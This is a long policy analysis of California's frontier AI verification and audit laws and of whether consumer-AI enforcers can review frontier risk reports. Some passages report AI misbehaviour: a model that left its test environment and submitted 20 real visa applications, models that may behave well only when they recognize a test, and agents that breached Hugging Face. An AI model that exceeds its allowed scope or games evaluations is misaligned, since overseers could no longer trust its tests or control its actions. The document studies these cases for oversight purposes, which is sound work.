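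Legislators widened the definition. The version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* covered only audits that a state statute required. California had no such requirement as late as July 2026, so under that version the registry would have covered almost nothing.

Capability evaluations are a harder case because a laboratory that tests whether a model can design a dangerous virus is measuring the model, not the company's controls. The test probably counts as part of a covered audit if the laboratory runs it to check a promise in a safety framework, but probably not if a developer commissions it as research. The Government Operations Agency could clear this up by writing regulations.

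The agency also registers auditors without testing their skill. An auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, the California laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its procedures, and the agency issues a number. The law requires each audit team to have the expertise its audit needs. But the agency can investigate only after a complaint, so it might never look at an incompetent auditor whose clients are happy.

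Licensed accountants can meet the independence and competence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. So an accounting firm could register for both lending and frontier safety work. Someone who performs bias audits under New York City's hiring law could also register, without passing a biosecurity exam.

So the registry mainly transfers rules on independence, record-keeping and complaints from consumer AI oversight to frontier oversight. It may also transfer a little money, because registration fees are meant to help pay for the final version and discrimination auditors will probably outnumber frontier auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

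The independence rules bar an auditor from reviewing its own work or having a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. Nobody can audit a former employer within 12 months of leaving a job that involved the subject of the audit. An auditor's employees can report violations to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation.

Earlier versions of the law barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit. The weaker rule matters more for frontier work than for most consumer work, since AI companies are the obvious next employer for someone who is good at testing frontier models.

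The audit report could be valuable to an attorney general. It must describe deficiencies, gaps in the auditor's access, and whether the company followed the internal safety protocols within the audit's scope. For a frontier developer, that comes close to the consistency check SB 53 calls for. But the report goes to the client, not the state.

The auditor has to keep its evidence for ten years, so the attorney general could subpoena it. A developer's lawyers may therefore advise against commissioning a voluntary audit that could document the company's violations.

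### What Newsom ordered and what his agency proposed

On 18 September, after a series of hacks by AI agents, California Governor Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to bring forward its work under both laws. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) can't change the statutes, though.

| Step | Deadline in the statute | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish requirements and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
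| Open the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Stop unregistered auditors from selling covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |
| Make developers use an IVO | No such duty | No such duty |

Registration will therefore be voluntary for auditors between December 2027 and January 2029. Both of the order's deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Nobody can sue the state for missing them, and the next governor could withdraw the order.

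That looks unlikely. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to build on Newsom's work and to move quickly with the legislature on independent verification, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

The order also directed the agency to consider whether California should strengthen its laws by embedding IVOs in developers' labs, having IVOs verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and making companies report more incidents in which they lose control of a model. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that these proposals revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

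The agency's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It consists of proposals, none of which is law. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes them, the agency recommends:

- baseline safety standards set by the state, which all AI companies would have to follow;
- mandatory independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment;
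- wider incident reporting and verified plans for shutting models down;
- state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, says the agency also wants to require that evaluators be embedded in developers' labs.

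For now, an IVO can check a company only against SB 53's disclosure rules, the company's own promises or the IVO's own methods. The state standards in these proposals would let it report that a company's safeguards fall short of the legal minimum.

California could avoid building a large testing laboratory, but it would still need technical experts on staff to write those standards and to decide when to shut a model down.

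Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the report. Freedman called the report "a full-throated endorsement of IVOs" and congratulated her. Her role makes the endorsement weaker evidence than one from a panel with no stake in the idea, although the other three advisers could have objected.

### Who can judge the verifiers

To certify an IVO, an official has to judge whether its tests are demanding enough, which takes the same expertise as reviewing a developer's own tests. The state was supposed to rely on the IVOs for that expertise.

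Supporters can reply that certifying a few verifiers takes far fewer experts than testing every model. The agency can consult academics and federal agencies, and SB 813 tells it to consider existing standards before writing its own criteria. Ordinary licensing officials can check much of what the law lists, such as conflicts of interest, missing records and false statements in an application. This reply is fairly convincing on whether the agency can tell if an IVO is honest and well run, but less so on whether it can tell if the IVO's methods work.

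The compulsory working groups will bring in technical knowledge, but partly from the companies that IVOs will assess. Including competitors should stop one developer from writing criteria that suit only itself, but all the developers still have an interest in tests that are cheap and easy to pass.

Under Hadfield's approach, governments would hold verifiers accountable for results. That works reasonably well when harm is common. If a verifier approves a lending model that then rejects qualified Black applicants, an investigator can find those applicants in the lender's records. But good and bad verifiers of catastrophic risk could both go years without a catastrophe, and during that time governments couldn't use results to tell them apart.

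The agency could look for evidence sooner by giving several applicants the same model, with a dangerous capability already known to the agency, and seeing which applicants find it. SB 813 doesn't require such a trial, but the agency could probably include one in its application process. It would need help from a developer or a federal laboratory to set the trial up.

There may be few applicants to choose from. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a lack of talent is not the main obstacle, even though developers employ most of the experts. It cites organizations such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and argues that a legal requirement would create the demand that draws engineers and auditors into the field. If so, SB 813 may not attract many people while hiring an IVO remains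 voluntary.

Giving private bodies more power would also create legal risk. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* compares an early version of the bill with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokers. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against FINRA because it had expelled a brokerage without adequate government oversight. California's IVOs can't punish anyone, so the problem barely arises under the current law. It could arise if legislators let an IVO decide whether a company may release a model.

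### Who chooses and pays them

The Institute for Law & AI's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. SB 813 stops a company from paying more for a good result, but an IVO may still worry that a harsh report will lose it next year's contract. If several IVOs compete, the developer can pick the one it expects to be most lenient, so the competition that was supposed to improve the tests could make them easier.

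An outside body may need a developer's tools as well as its money. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents, it used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR also relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the incident. None of this means that METR went easy on OpenAI. It isn't clear, though, how California's agency would treat free credits when it judges independence.

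The Fortune commentary answers with the example of financial audits, which became an expected sign of credibility even though companies pay for their own. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because investors lose money when accounts are wrong and so have a strong reason to demand a strict auditor. But much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who had never bought anything from the developer.

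Publishing the verifier's conclusions would help. Anthropic has proposed that independent evaluators with no financial interest in the developer get access to its unredacted risk report and most capable models, then publish a review that identifies where they disagree with the company. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described these proposals in July, but SB 813 gives IVOs no right of access and doesn't require them to publish reviews of individual developers.

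The state could also choose the verifier and charge the developer. The November report leaves the questions of who chooses and who pays to the legislature, according to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called this "an encouraging sign". New York and Illinois already make large developers pay the cost of administering the states' frontier AI laws, so a similar charge for verification would not be a big change.

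LawAI would prefer mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to hire strict testers. But Fortune notes that insurers don't yet have a trusted outside basis for pricing catastrophic AI risk. They would probably need something like IVOs to provide one. Insurers also pay only up to a policy's limit, so an insurer with $1 billion at stake has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

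## Do the two kinds of review need the same skills?

Both kinds of review require someone to read what a company writes about its AI and decide whether to believe it. An investigator who has spent years on hiring software might find most of a frontier developer's risk report familiar, or might struggle to follow it. To see which is more likely, it helps to follow one reviewer through both kinds of document and note what the reviewer has to know for each.

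### A discrimination impact assessment

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to choose which job applicants to interview. The company's impact assessment, a written analysis of harms the tool may cause, contains this table. The numbers are all invented for this example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Selected by the tool | 60 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 45% |

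For a completeness check, the reviewer checks whether the assessment includes everything the law requires, such as selection rates for each group. This takes a few minutes and requires no statistics.

Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives 0.67. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage.

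The gap could still be luck, so the reviewer runs a two-proportion z-test:

1. If the tool treated both groups alike, the best estimate of their shared selection rate would be 150 out of 400, or 37.5%.
2. At that rate, the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points.
3. The actual gap is 15 points. Dividing 15 by 4.8 gives a z statistic of about 3.1.

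Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 500.

The reviewer needs both calculations because the ratio alone can be misleading. If the tool had selected 6 of 20 applicants from one group and 9 of 20 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would be about 1, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in three. With 4,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 40% and 45%, the ratio would be 0.89, above the four-fifths threshold, but z would be 4.5. Under the regulation, a difference too small to fail the four-fifths rule can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* shows that the rule can produce large errors in both directions.

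Anyone who has taken an introductory statistics course could do all of this. Knowing when to distrust the table is harder. Suppose the company was filling two jobs, one much easier to get than the other. For the easier job, the tool selected 30 of 50 applicants from Group A and 75 of 125 from Group B, which is 60% of each. For the harder job, it selected 30 of 150 and 15 of 75, which is 20% of each. The totals match the table, but Group A did worse overall because more of its members applied for the harder job. Pooling jobs can also hide a real disparity, so an experienced reviewer asks for the results job by job.

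In a consistency check, the reviewer gets the applicant records and recounts them. The reviewer also checks whether the company left out people who abandoned the application halfway, and whether it assessed the same version of the tool that it uses. States that bring discrimination cases over AI need these same records, and their investigators know how to ask for them.

An adequacy judgment requires deciding whether the disparity is justified. An employer can usually defend a tool by showing that it predicts job performance, and the state can respond that a fairer tool would have worked as well. Most lawyers would hire an industrial psychologist to help with these arguments. So even consumer work needs outside experts for the deepest level of review, but they are fairly easy to find, and courts have decades of experience with the question.

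### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

A frontier developer may need to know whether its model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, but testing this directly would be unethical. Researchers instead run uplift trials. They give some people access to AI and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do at harmless tasks that need similar skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was whether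 participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned to compare the groups with a two-proportion z-test, the test the reviewer used on the hiring tool, but switched to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, because so few participants succeeded. The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759).

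It would be easy to conclude that AI makes no difference. Before accepting that, the reviewer should calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well:

1. The difference is 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points, slightly against the AI group.
2. The standard error is √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) = 0.038, or 3.8 points.
3. The interval is −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, which runs from about −8.8 to +6.1 points.

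This formula is rough when only nine people have succeeded. Newcombe's method, which handles small counts better, gives an interval of −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. At the upper end, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 13.5%, which is about 70 extra successes for every 1,000 novices. Hong and colleagues' interval for the ratio of the two success rates is also wide, from 0.24 to 2.62.

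The researchers acknowledge that they designed the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and that the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Some of the other results favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

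A developer could therefore truthfully write that the trial found no significant difference in completing the core tasks, but it would be misleading to write that the trial had shown its model to be harmless. Consumer lawyers know this distinction from advertising cases, and an employer with 20 applicants in each group could make the same mistake about its hiring tool. So an investigator who has worked on hiring could probably follow the trial's statistics with a little help.

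### What the reviewer still has to ask

A reviewer can confirm that the calculation is correct and still not know whether the trial's result applies to the developer's model. Participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and GPT-5 became available partway through. The result reflects a mixture of mid-2025 models, so it is weak evidence about any one of them and even weaker evidence about a model released in late 2026.

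More recent evidence points to larger effects, at least on written and computer-based tasks. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that average scores in a trial of virology protocols ranged from 0.27 for people without the model to 0.68 for people using it as an agent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also found that AI substantially helped novices with computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours.

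Hong and colleagues suggest that tests like these overestimate how much AI helps in a laboratory, where people need manual skill and a trained eye. Participants in both of their groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A reviewer needs to know something about laboratory work to decide which kind of trial better represents the danger, and statistics won't help much with that decision.

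The reviewer should also ask how hard the testers tried to get the model to show what it can do, which AI researchers call elicitation. Participants in Hong's trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells might have got them better advice. A determined group with custom software might have got much more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

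The models in the trial also had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Testing without them makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but it doesn't show how the public product would behave. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much the setup matters. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, received several variants of the same OpenAI model with different safeguards. With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

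A company could describe any of these results as "the model" refusing or complying. An investigator would need to know that the variants exist and ask which one the company meant. SecureBio also worked quickly, delivering its final report 18 days after getting access and four days before the model's release. An attorney general's investigation can take more than 18 days just to obtain documents.

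Finally, the two kinds of review differ in who sets the threshold. Public officials wrote the four-fifths rule. For frontier risk, METR's *Common Elements* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, so developers mostly set their own thresholds and can change them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered any AI that could significantly help people planning an attack. Under the new wording, the AI must be able to do the work of experts who are hard to find. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may significantly help such attackers, but says they don't meet the new threshold.

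A paralegal could find that change by comparing the two versions. Judging whether it was justified is much harder. The old wording may have been so broad that a good textbook would have met it, or the company may have changed the wording because its models were about to meet it.

Researchers change thresholds for innocent reasons too. Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success by a factor of five after the laboratory work had ended. They say participants had received too little DNA to reach the original target. The change is less worrying than it sounds, because they made it before learning which participants belonged to which group and so could not easily have favoured one side. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over it. A reviewer has to know which of these facts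 are worrying.

### How a developer argues from such evidence

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations, of which Mythos has the looser safeguards. Anthropic divides dangerous chemical and biological capabilities into two levels. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could functionally replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new weapon.

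Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

Anthropic's argument now depends on the claims that expert talent is what limits the development of new weapons and that its model can't replace that talent. It doesn't claim that the model is useless to people with little training, which is the question Hong's trial addressed. A reviewer skilled with confidence intervals would have much less to calculate in assessing this argument than in assessing the trial.

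The evidence for the second claim comes largely from experts who spend time with the model and judge its ideas. *CB Threat Models*, from the same online summary of the April card, lists weaknesses such experts found in Mythos Preview. For example, it over-engineered its plans and couldn't tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to substitute for an expert. No participant in a related trial produced a plan that expert graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out. To check these judgments, a state would need its own experts or a very good reason to trust Anthropic's.

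Still, outsiders can find some of the weak points by reading. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion on the public evidence, but makes several criticisms of how the company reached it:

- Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the key evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.
- In one biology task, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on its use of tools and about $50 worth of text to work with. The review estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.
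- Anthropic has not disclosed any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, although it gave outsiders a similar version to test for other risks.

An experienced consumer investigator could have noticed the small number of experts and the lack of an outside check. The investigator might also have noticed the unequal budgets, but they would look like a technicality to someone who didn't know that AI models often do much better on hard tasks with more computing time.

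Small samples are common in this work. In an earlier Anthropic trial on acquiring biological weapons, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). If nobody in a group of ten succeeds at a task, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Firms without a biology laboratory can evidently grade such trials once specialists have written the rubric.

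METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgment about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The model had become too good for most of the company's autonomy tests to be informative. An attorney general could easily establish what the 16 people answered, but it is less clear what anyone outside the company should conclude from their answers.

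Mistakes in assessing one model can also carry over to the next. Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 argued that this model was below CB-2 partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. That argument is reasonable if Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 correctly, but a reviewer can't check that from the newer card alone.

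### Three levels of review for a risk report

A completeness check on a document like this is mostly ordinary work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has separately numbered sections for threat models, limitations, changes to thresholds and redactions. An investigator with a list of required subjects could find most of them using the table of contents. Some items need more thought. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes that a framework under SB 53 must define when a developer has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report. A reviewer who doesn't know how developers update their models may not notice when that definition has almost no content.

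In a consistency check, the investigator asks for the evidence behind the company's statements: how many experts took part, which variant they used, and whether the company left out an inconvenient result. These are good questions for a subpoena, but the answers can go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that model cards describe safeguards at launch, while refusals can change later. SecureBio's test has 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. One Anthropic model's score for answering the harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. If a company's statement about its safeguards was true in October and false in November, the investigator has to know to ask about the date.

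Judging whether the August report is adequate would be very different from reviewing a hiring case. Anthropic bases its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend, on eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that its analysis of the possible threats is sufficient. Anthropic admits that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass every evaluation in the report. Hiring audits don't normally face this problem, because a tool that ranks CVs normally gives the same ranking whether or not an auditor is watching.

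The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Discrimination law offers no guidance on how much weight a state investigator should give a model's opinion of its own developer's safety case.

No law sets a substantive standard for releasing a frontier model (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so officials don't have to make this judgment. But the good-faith defence could force the state's lawyers to argue about the same evidence.

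### Reviewing frameworks and sorting incident reports

A state receives safety frameworks and information about incidents as well as risk reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include the level of detail in the frameworks and the sorting of incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. No settled rule determines either choice.

Whether anyone can do a consistency check depends largely on how detailed the company's framework is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which examined twelve companies, found that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify. If a company promises outside testing only "where appropriate", for example, a lawyer first needs an expert to help prove that testing was appropriate. The paper also found that companies often put off specifying details, so reviewers can't assess some safeguards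 until the risk has arrived. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, which also leaves an investigator with fewer records to request.

Consumer lawyers are good at spotting vague promises. But a state that wants better frameworks also has to tell developers what to write instead, and these lawyers may not know which precise promises are feasible.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say that SB 53's disclosures should generate evidence about AI risks so that legislators can make better policy later, a purpose that has little to do with lawsuits. A lawyer reads a framework to find a violation, while an analyst looking for evidence would compare frameworks across companies and notice, for instance, that several developers had run out of useful tests for the same danger. An office that reads only for violations would miss this important finding, because no company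 would have broken the law.

It is harder to say whether triage, the sorting of incident reports, requires the same skills. Under SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, a report needs to include only the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Someone has to decide from perhaps one paragraph whether to alert the governor or just file the report.

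An incident at Anthropic shows why this can be difficult. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

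This almost certainly wouldn't count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody died or was hurt and Hoefer doesn't describe the model deceiving Anthropic to get around its controls. A lawyer could reach that conclusion quickly and close the file. A technical reviewer would worry more that the model had left its test environment and acted on a real system after a routine failure. The same behaviour could do far more damage on a website that controls physical equipment.

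Attorneys general already sort large numbers of consumer complaints, and some of that practice will help, such as knowing how to log a report, protect the person who sent it and prioritize urgent cases. But consumer offices often find problems by counting complaints. Three hundred complaints about one lender show a pattern even if no single complaint proves much. Serious frontier incidents should be rare, so reviewers have to recognize what a single report means.

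Triage is also of little use if nobody can investigate the incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that anyone independently investigates incidents or uses them to improve safety. When OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the investigations were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered. An investigator would have to work out why the agents behaved as they did. Computer forensics staff could do part of this by tracing what happened on the machines involved, but the rest is a research problem even for the developer.

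### Which skills carry over

The table takes an experienced consumer AI investigator as its starting point. The ratings are judgments from the two examples, not measurements.

| Skill | In the hiring case | In the frontier case | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a document with a legal list | Are there rates for every group? | Does the framework cover all ten subjects? | Yes |
| Getting records and comparing them with statements | Applicant files, tool versions, emails | Test logs, contracts, earlier thresholds | Yes |
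| Spotting vague or misleading wording | "No evidence of bias" from 40 applicants | "No significant difference" from nine successes | Yes, once someone has explained the statistics |
| Statistics | Ratios and z-tests | Confidence intervals, power, pooled models | In part |
| Rerunning the company's analysis | Needs a spreadsheet and the applicant records | May need the model, its variants and new participants | In part |
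| Triage | Finds patterns in many complaints | Has to recognize one serious report | In part |
| Protecting sensitive material | Personal data and trade secrets | Also information that could help build a weapon | In part |
| Eliciting a model's abilities | Rarely needed | Central to any capability evaluation | No |
| Biology, chemistry and offensive cybersecurity | Not needed | Needed to judge tests and safeguards | No |
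| Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Has a public guideline and decades of case law | Has no agreed standard | No |

Most of what the current laws require is in the upper half of the table, which supports the case for existing enforcers. The case against them is that the good-faith defence might push even an ordinary false-statement case into the bottom rows. Outside experts, such as the third-party verifiers that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes, could handle those rows, but only after someone in the office realizes there is a question to ask.

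So the most important thing to know is how often a good consumer investigator, working without a specialist, would notice that something is wrong with a frontier risk report. A state could measure this by planting flaws in realistic reports, such as a test of the wrong model variant, a null result from a tiny trial, a threshold that changed between versions, or an evaluation that gave the model too little computing time. Consumer investigators and frontier specialists would then review the same reports separately, without knowing how many flaws to look for. Some reports should contain no planted flaws, so that the state can also identify reviewers who object to everything.

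The trial doesn't need to be large. If specialists would find 80% of the flaws and consumer investigators 50%, about 40 chances to find a flaw per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. That takes ten reviewers per group, each checking material that contains four flaws, though the state should recruit somewhat more because a reviewer who finds one flaw is more likely to find the next.

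If the consumer investigators did about as well as the specialists, states could reasonably leave the first reading to existing offices and hire experts case by case. If the investigators missed most of the technical flaws even after a few weeks of training, states would need specialists to read the reports from the start. If they caught the moved threshold and the tiny trial but missed the wrong variant and the short computing budget, a few technologists working beside them would probably be enough for consistency checks.

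## What enforcement of consumer AI laws has shown so far

No state has run a test with planted flaws, so the best available evidence is how enforcement offices have used existing consumer AI laws. Some offices have won useful settlements, but very few have had to find a mistake in a company's analysis of its own AI system, which is the experience that would help most with frontier risk reports.

### Colorado's impact assessments

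Colorado was supposed to provide much of the experience with enforcing consumer AI laws. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies that use "high-risk" AI systems to write impact assessments about discrimination and show them to the attorney general on request.

No company ever had to comply with Colorado's AI Act. Legislators moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, and Attorney General Phil Weiser joined xAI in asking the federal court for a pause. The court's order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), barred Weiser from even investigating violations that occurred before the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction or in the 14 days after that ruling. The order also covered any replacement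 law passed in the same session.

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. CBS News (2026) reported that Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the original "pretty aggressive" at the signing. The new law drops the impact assessments and the notices that companies would have sent the attorney general about high-risk systems.

From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires companies to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, such as a loan or a job. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's part in it. Companies must also keep records, which may include version numbers and change logs, for three years. Those records would help an investigator check whether a company tested the same version it used,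 but the law doesn't require anyone to record whether a tool discriminates.

A narrower duty survives in the Colorado Privacy Act, an older law that requires companies to assess risky profiling of consumers and give the attorney general the assessment on request. The act protects people only in their personal and household lives, so it doesn't cover hiring tools.

The legislature gave Weiser's department $46,190 for the new law's first budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time job. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the department's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations"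 at first. The Chamber objects that this promise doesn't bind the department. Even if it isn't binding, the promise suggests that the office will get little practice enforcing the law.

Starting in 2028, the attorney general must report to legislators each January how many suits the office has filed and how many companies it has given time to fix violations. These reports would be useful evidence, but the requirement expires on 1 January 2030, so legislators will receive only two.

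The office may learn more from Colorado's other new AI law, the Chatbot Safety Act. Operators must file a yearly report with the attorney general, including any extra metrics the attorney general considers necessary to judge whether their safeguards work. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says the office is writing rules on what these reports must contain. Choosing the metrics is technical work, because a chatbot might respond well to nearly every user who mentions suicide in plain words but badly to most users who only hint at it, and a poorly chosen metric would hide the difference. A state that asks frontier developers for evidence about their safeguards faces much the same problem. The chatbot law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has no reports yet.

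### Who has demanded an assessment

At least one attorney general has used a privacy law to demand companies' assessments of the privacy risks in how they handle people's data. Connecticut Attorney General William Tong writes in his office's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026) that the office "has requested and will continue to request" these data protection assessments in its investigations. Tong stresses the assessments about children, in which a company must say whether its service puts minors at heightened risk and how it will reduce that risk.

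It is much less clear that the office has used an assessment to prove anything. Tong describes no case that depended on one, and the children's privacy investigations given as examples were all still open. The office sent only two violation notices under the children's provisions in their first year or so. It relied more on requests for information because many of the problems were complex and "do not involve facial deficiencies", meaning that nobody could see them just by reading what the company had published.

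To find such problems, the office tested some products itself. It ran a fertility-tracking app on Apple and Android phones to see where the data went, and it found advertising software inside a popular game provider's apps. These tests show that a consumer office can do the technical work of checking a company's product as well as its paperwork. A capability evaluation is very different, because its result depends on how hard the tester tries, while whether an app sends data to an advertiser does not.

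Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States' Tech Hiring Push* (2025) describes similar work by California's privacy regulator. In its cases against Honda and the clothing company Todd Snyder, neither of which was about AI, investigators looked beyond the companies' privacy policies and examined how their systems handled customers' requests.

Connecticut's first completed case under its privacy act was much simpler, requiring little more than a check that a privacy notice was complete. The office told TicketNetwork in November 2023 that its notice was unreadable, left out important rights and included tools that didn't work. The company had 60 days to fix the notice but took until December 2024, and it paid $85,000.

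The office has far more practice handling data breach reports, and this experience may transfer best to frontier AI oversight. Companies sent it more than 1,830 breach notifications in 2025. Staff reviewed every one and issued 63 warning letters about delays. Omni Healthcare, which took more than 14 months to report a ransomware attack, paid $105,000.

The office also gained experience from these cases in arguing about when a deadline starts. Connecticut gives companies 60 days from the discovery of a breach, and the office counts from the first suspicious activity, even if the company hasn't yet worked out whose data it lost. Frontier developers will have the same reason to claim a late start for New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. A lawyer who has spent years handling companies' explanations for late breach notices would be well prepared for that dispute,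 even without knowing much about models.

Connecticut could also soon get more practice with assessments. Since July 2026, companies that profile consumers there have had to conduct impact assessments that consider factors listed in the law.

### What California's privacy agency will receive

The California Privacy Protection Agency will eventually receive filings from far more companies, but these won't automatically include the companies' risk assessments. The agency's regulations require businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, including the use of automated tools for significant decisions. The first filings, covering assessments from 2026 and 2027, are due on 1 April 2028.

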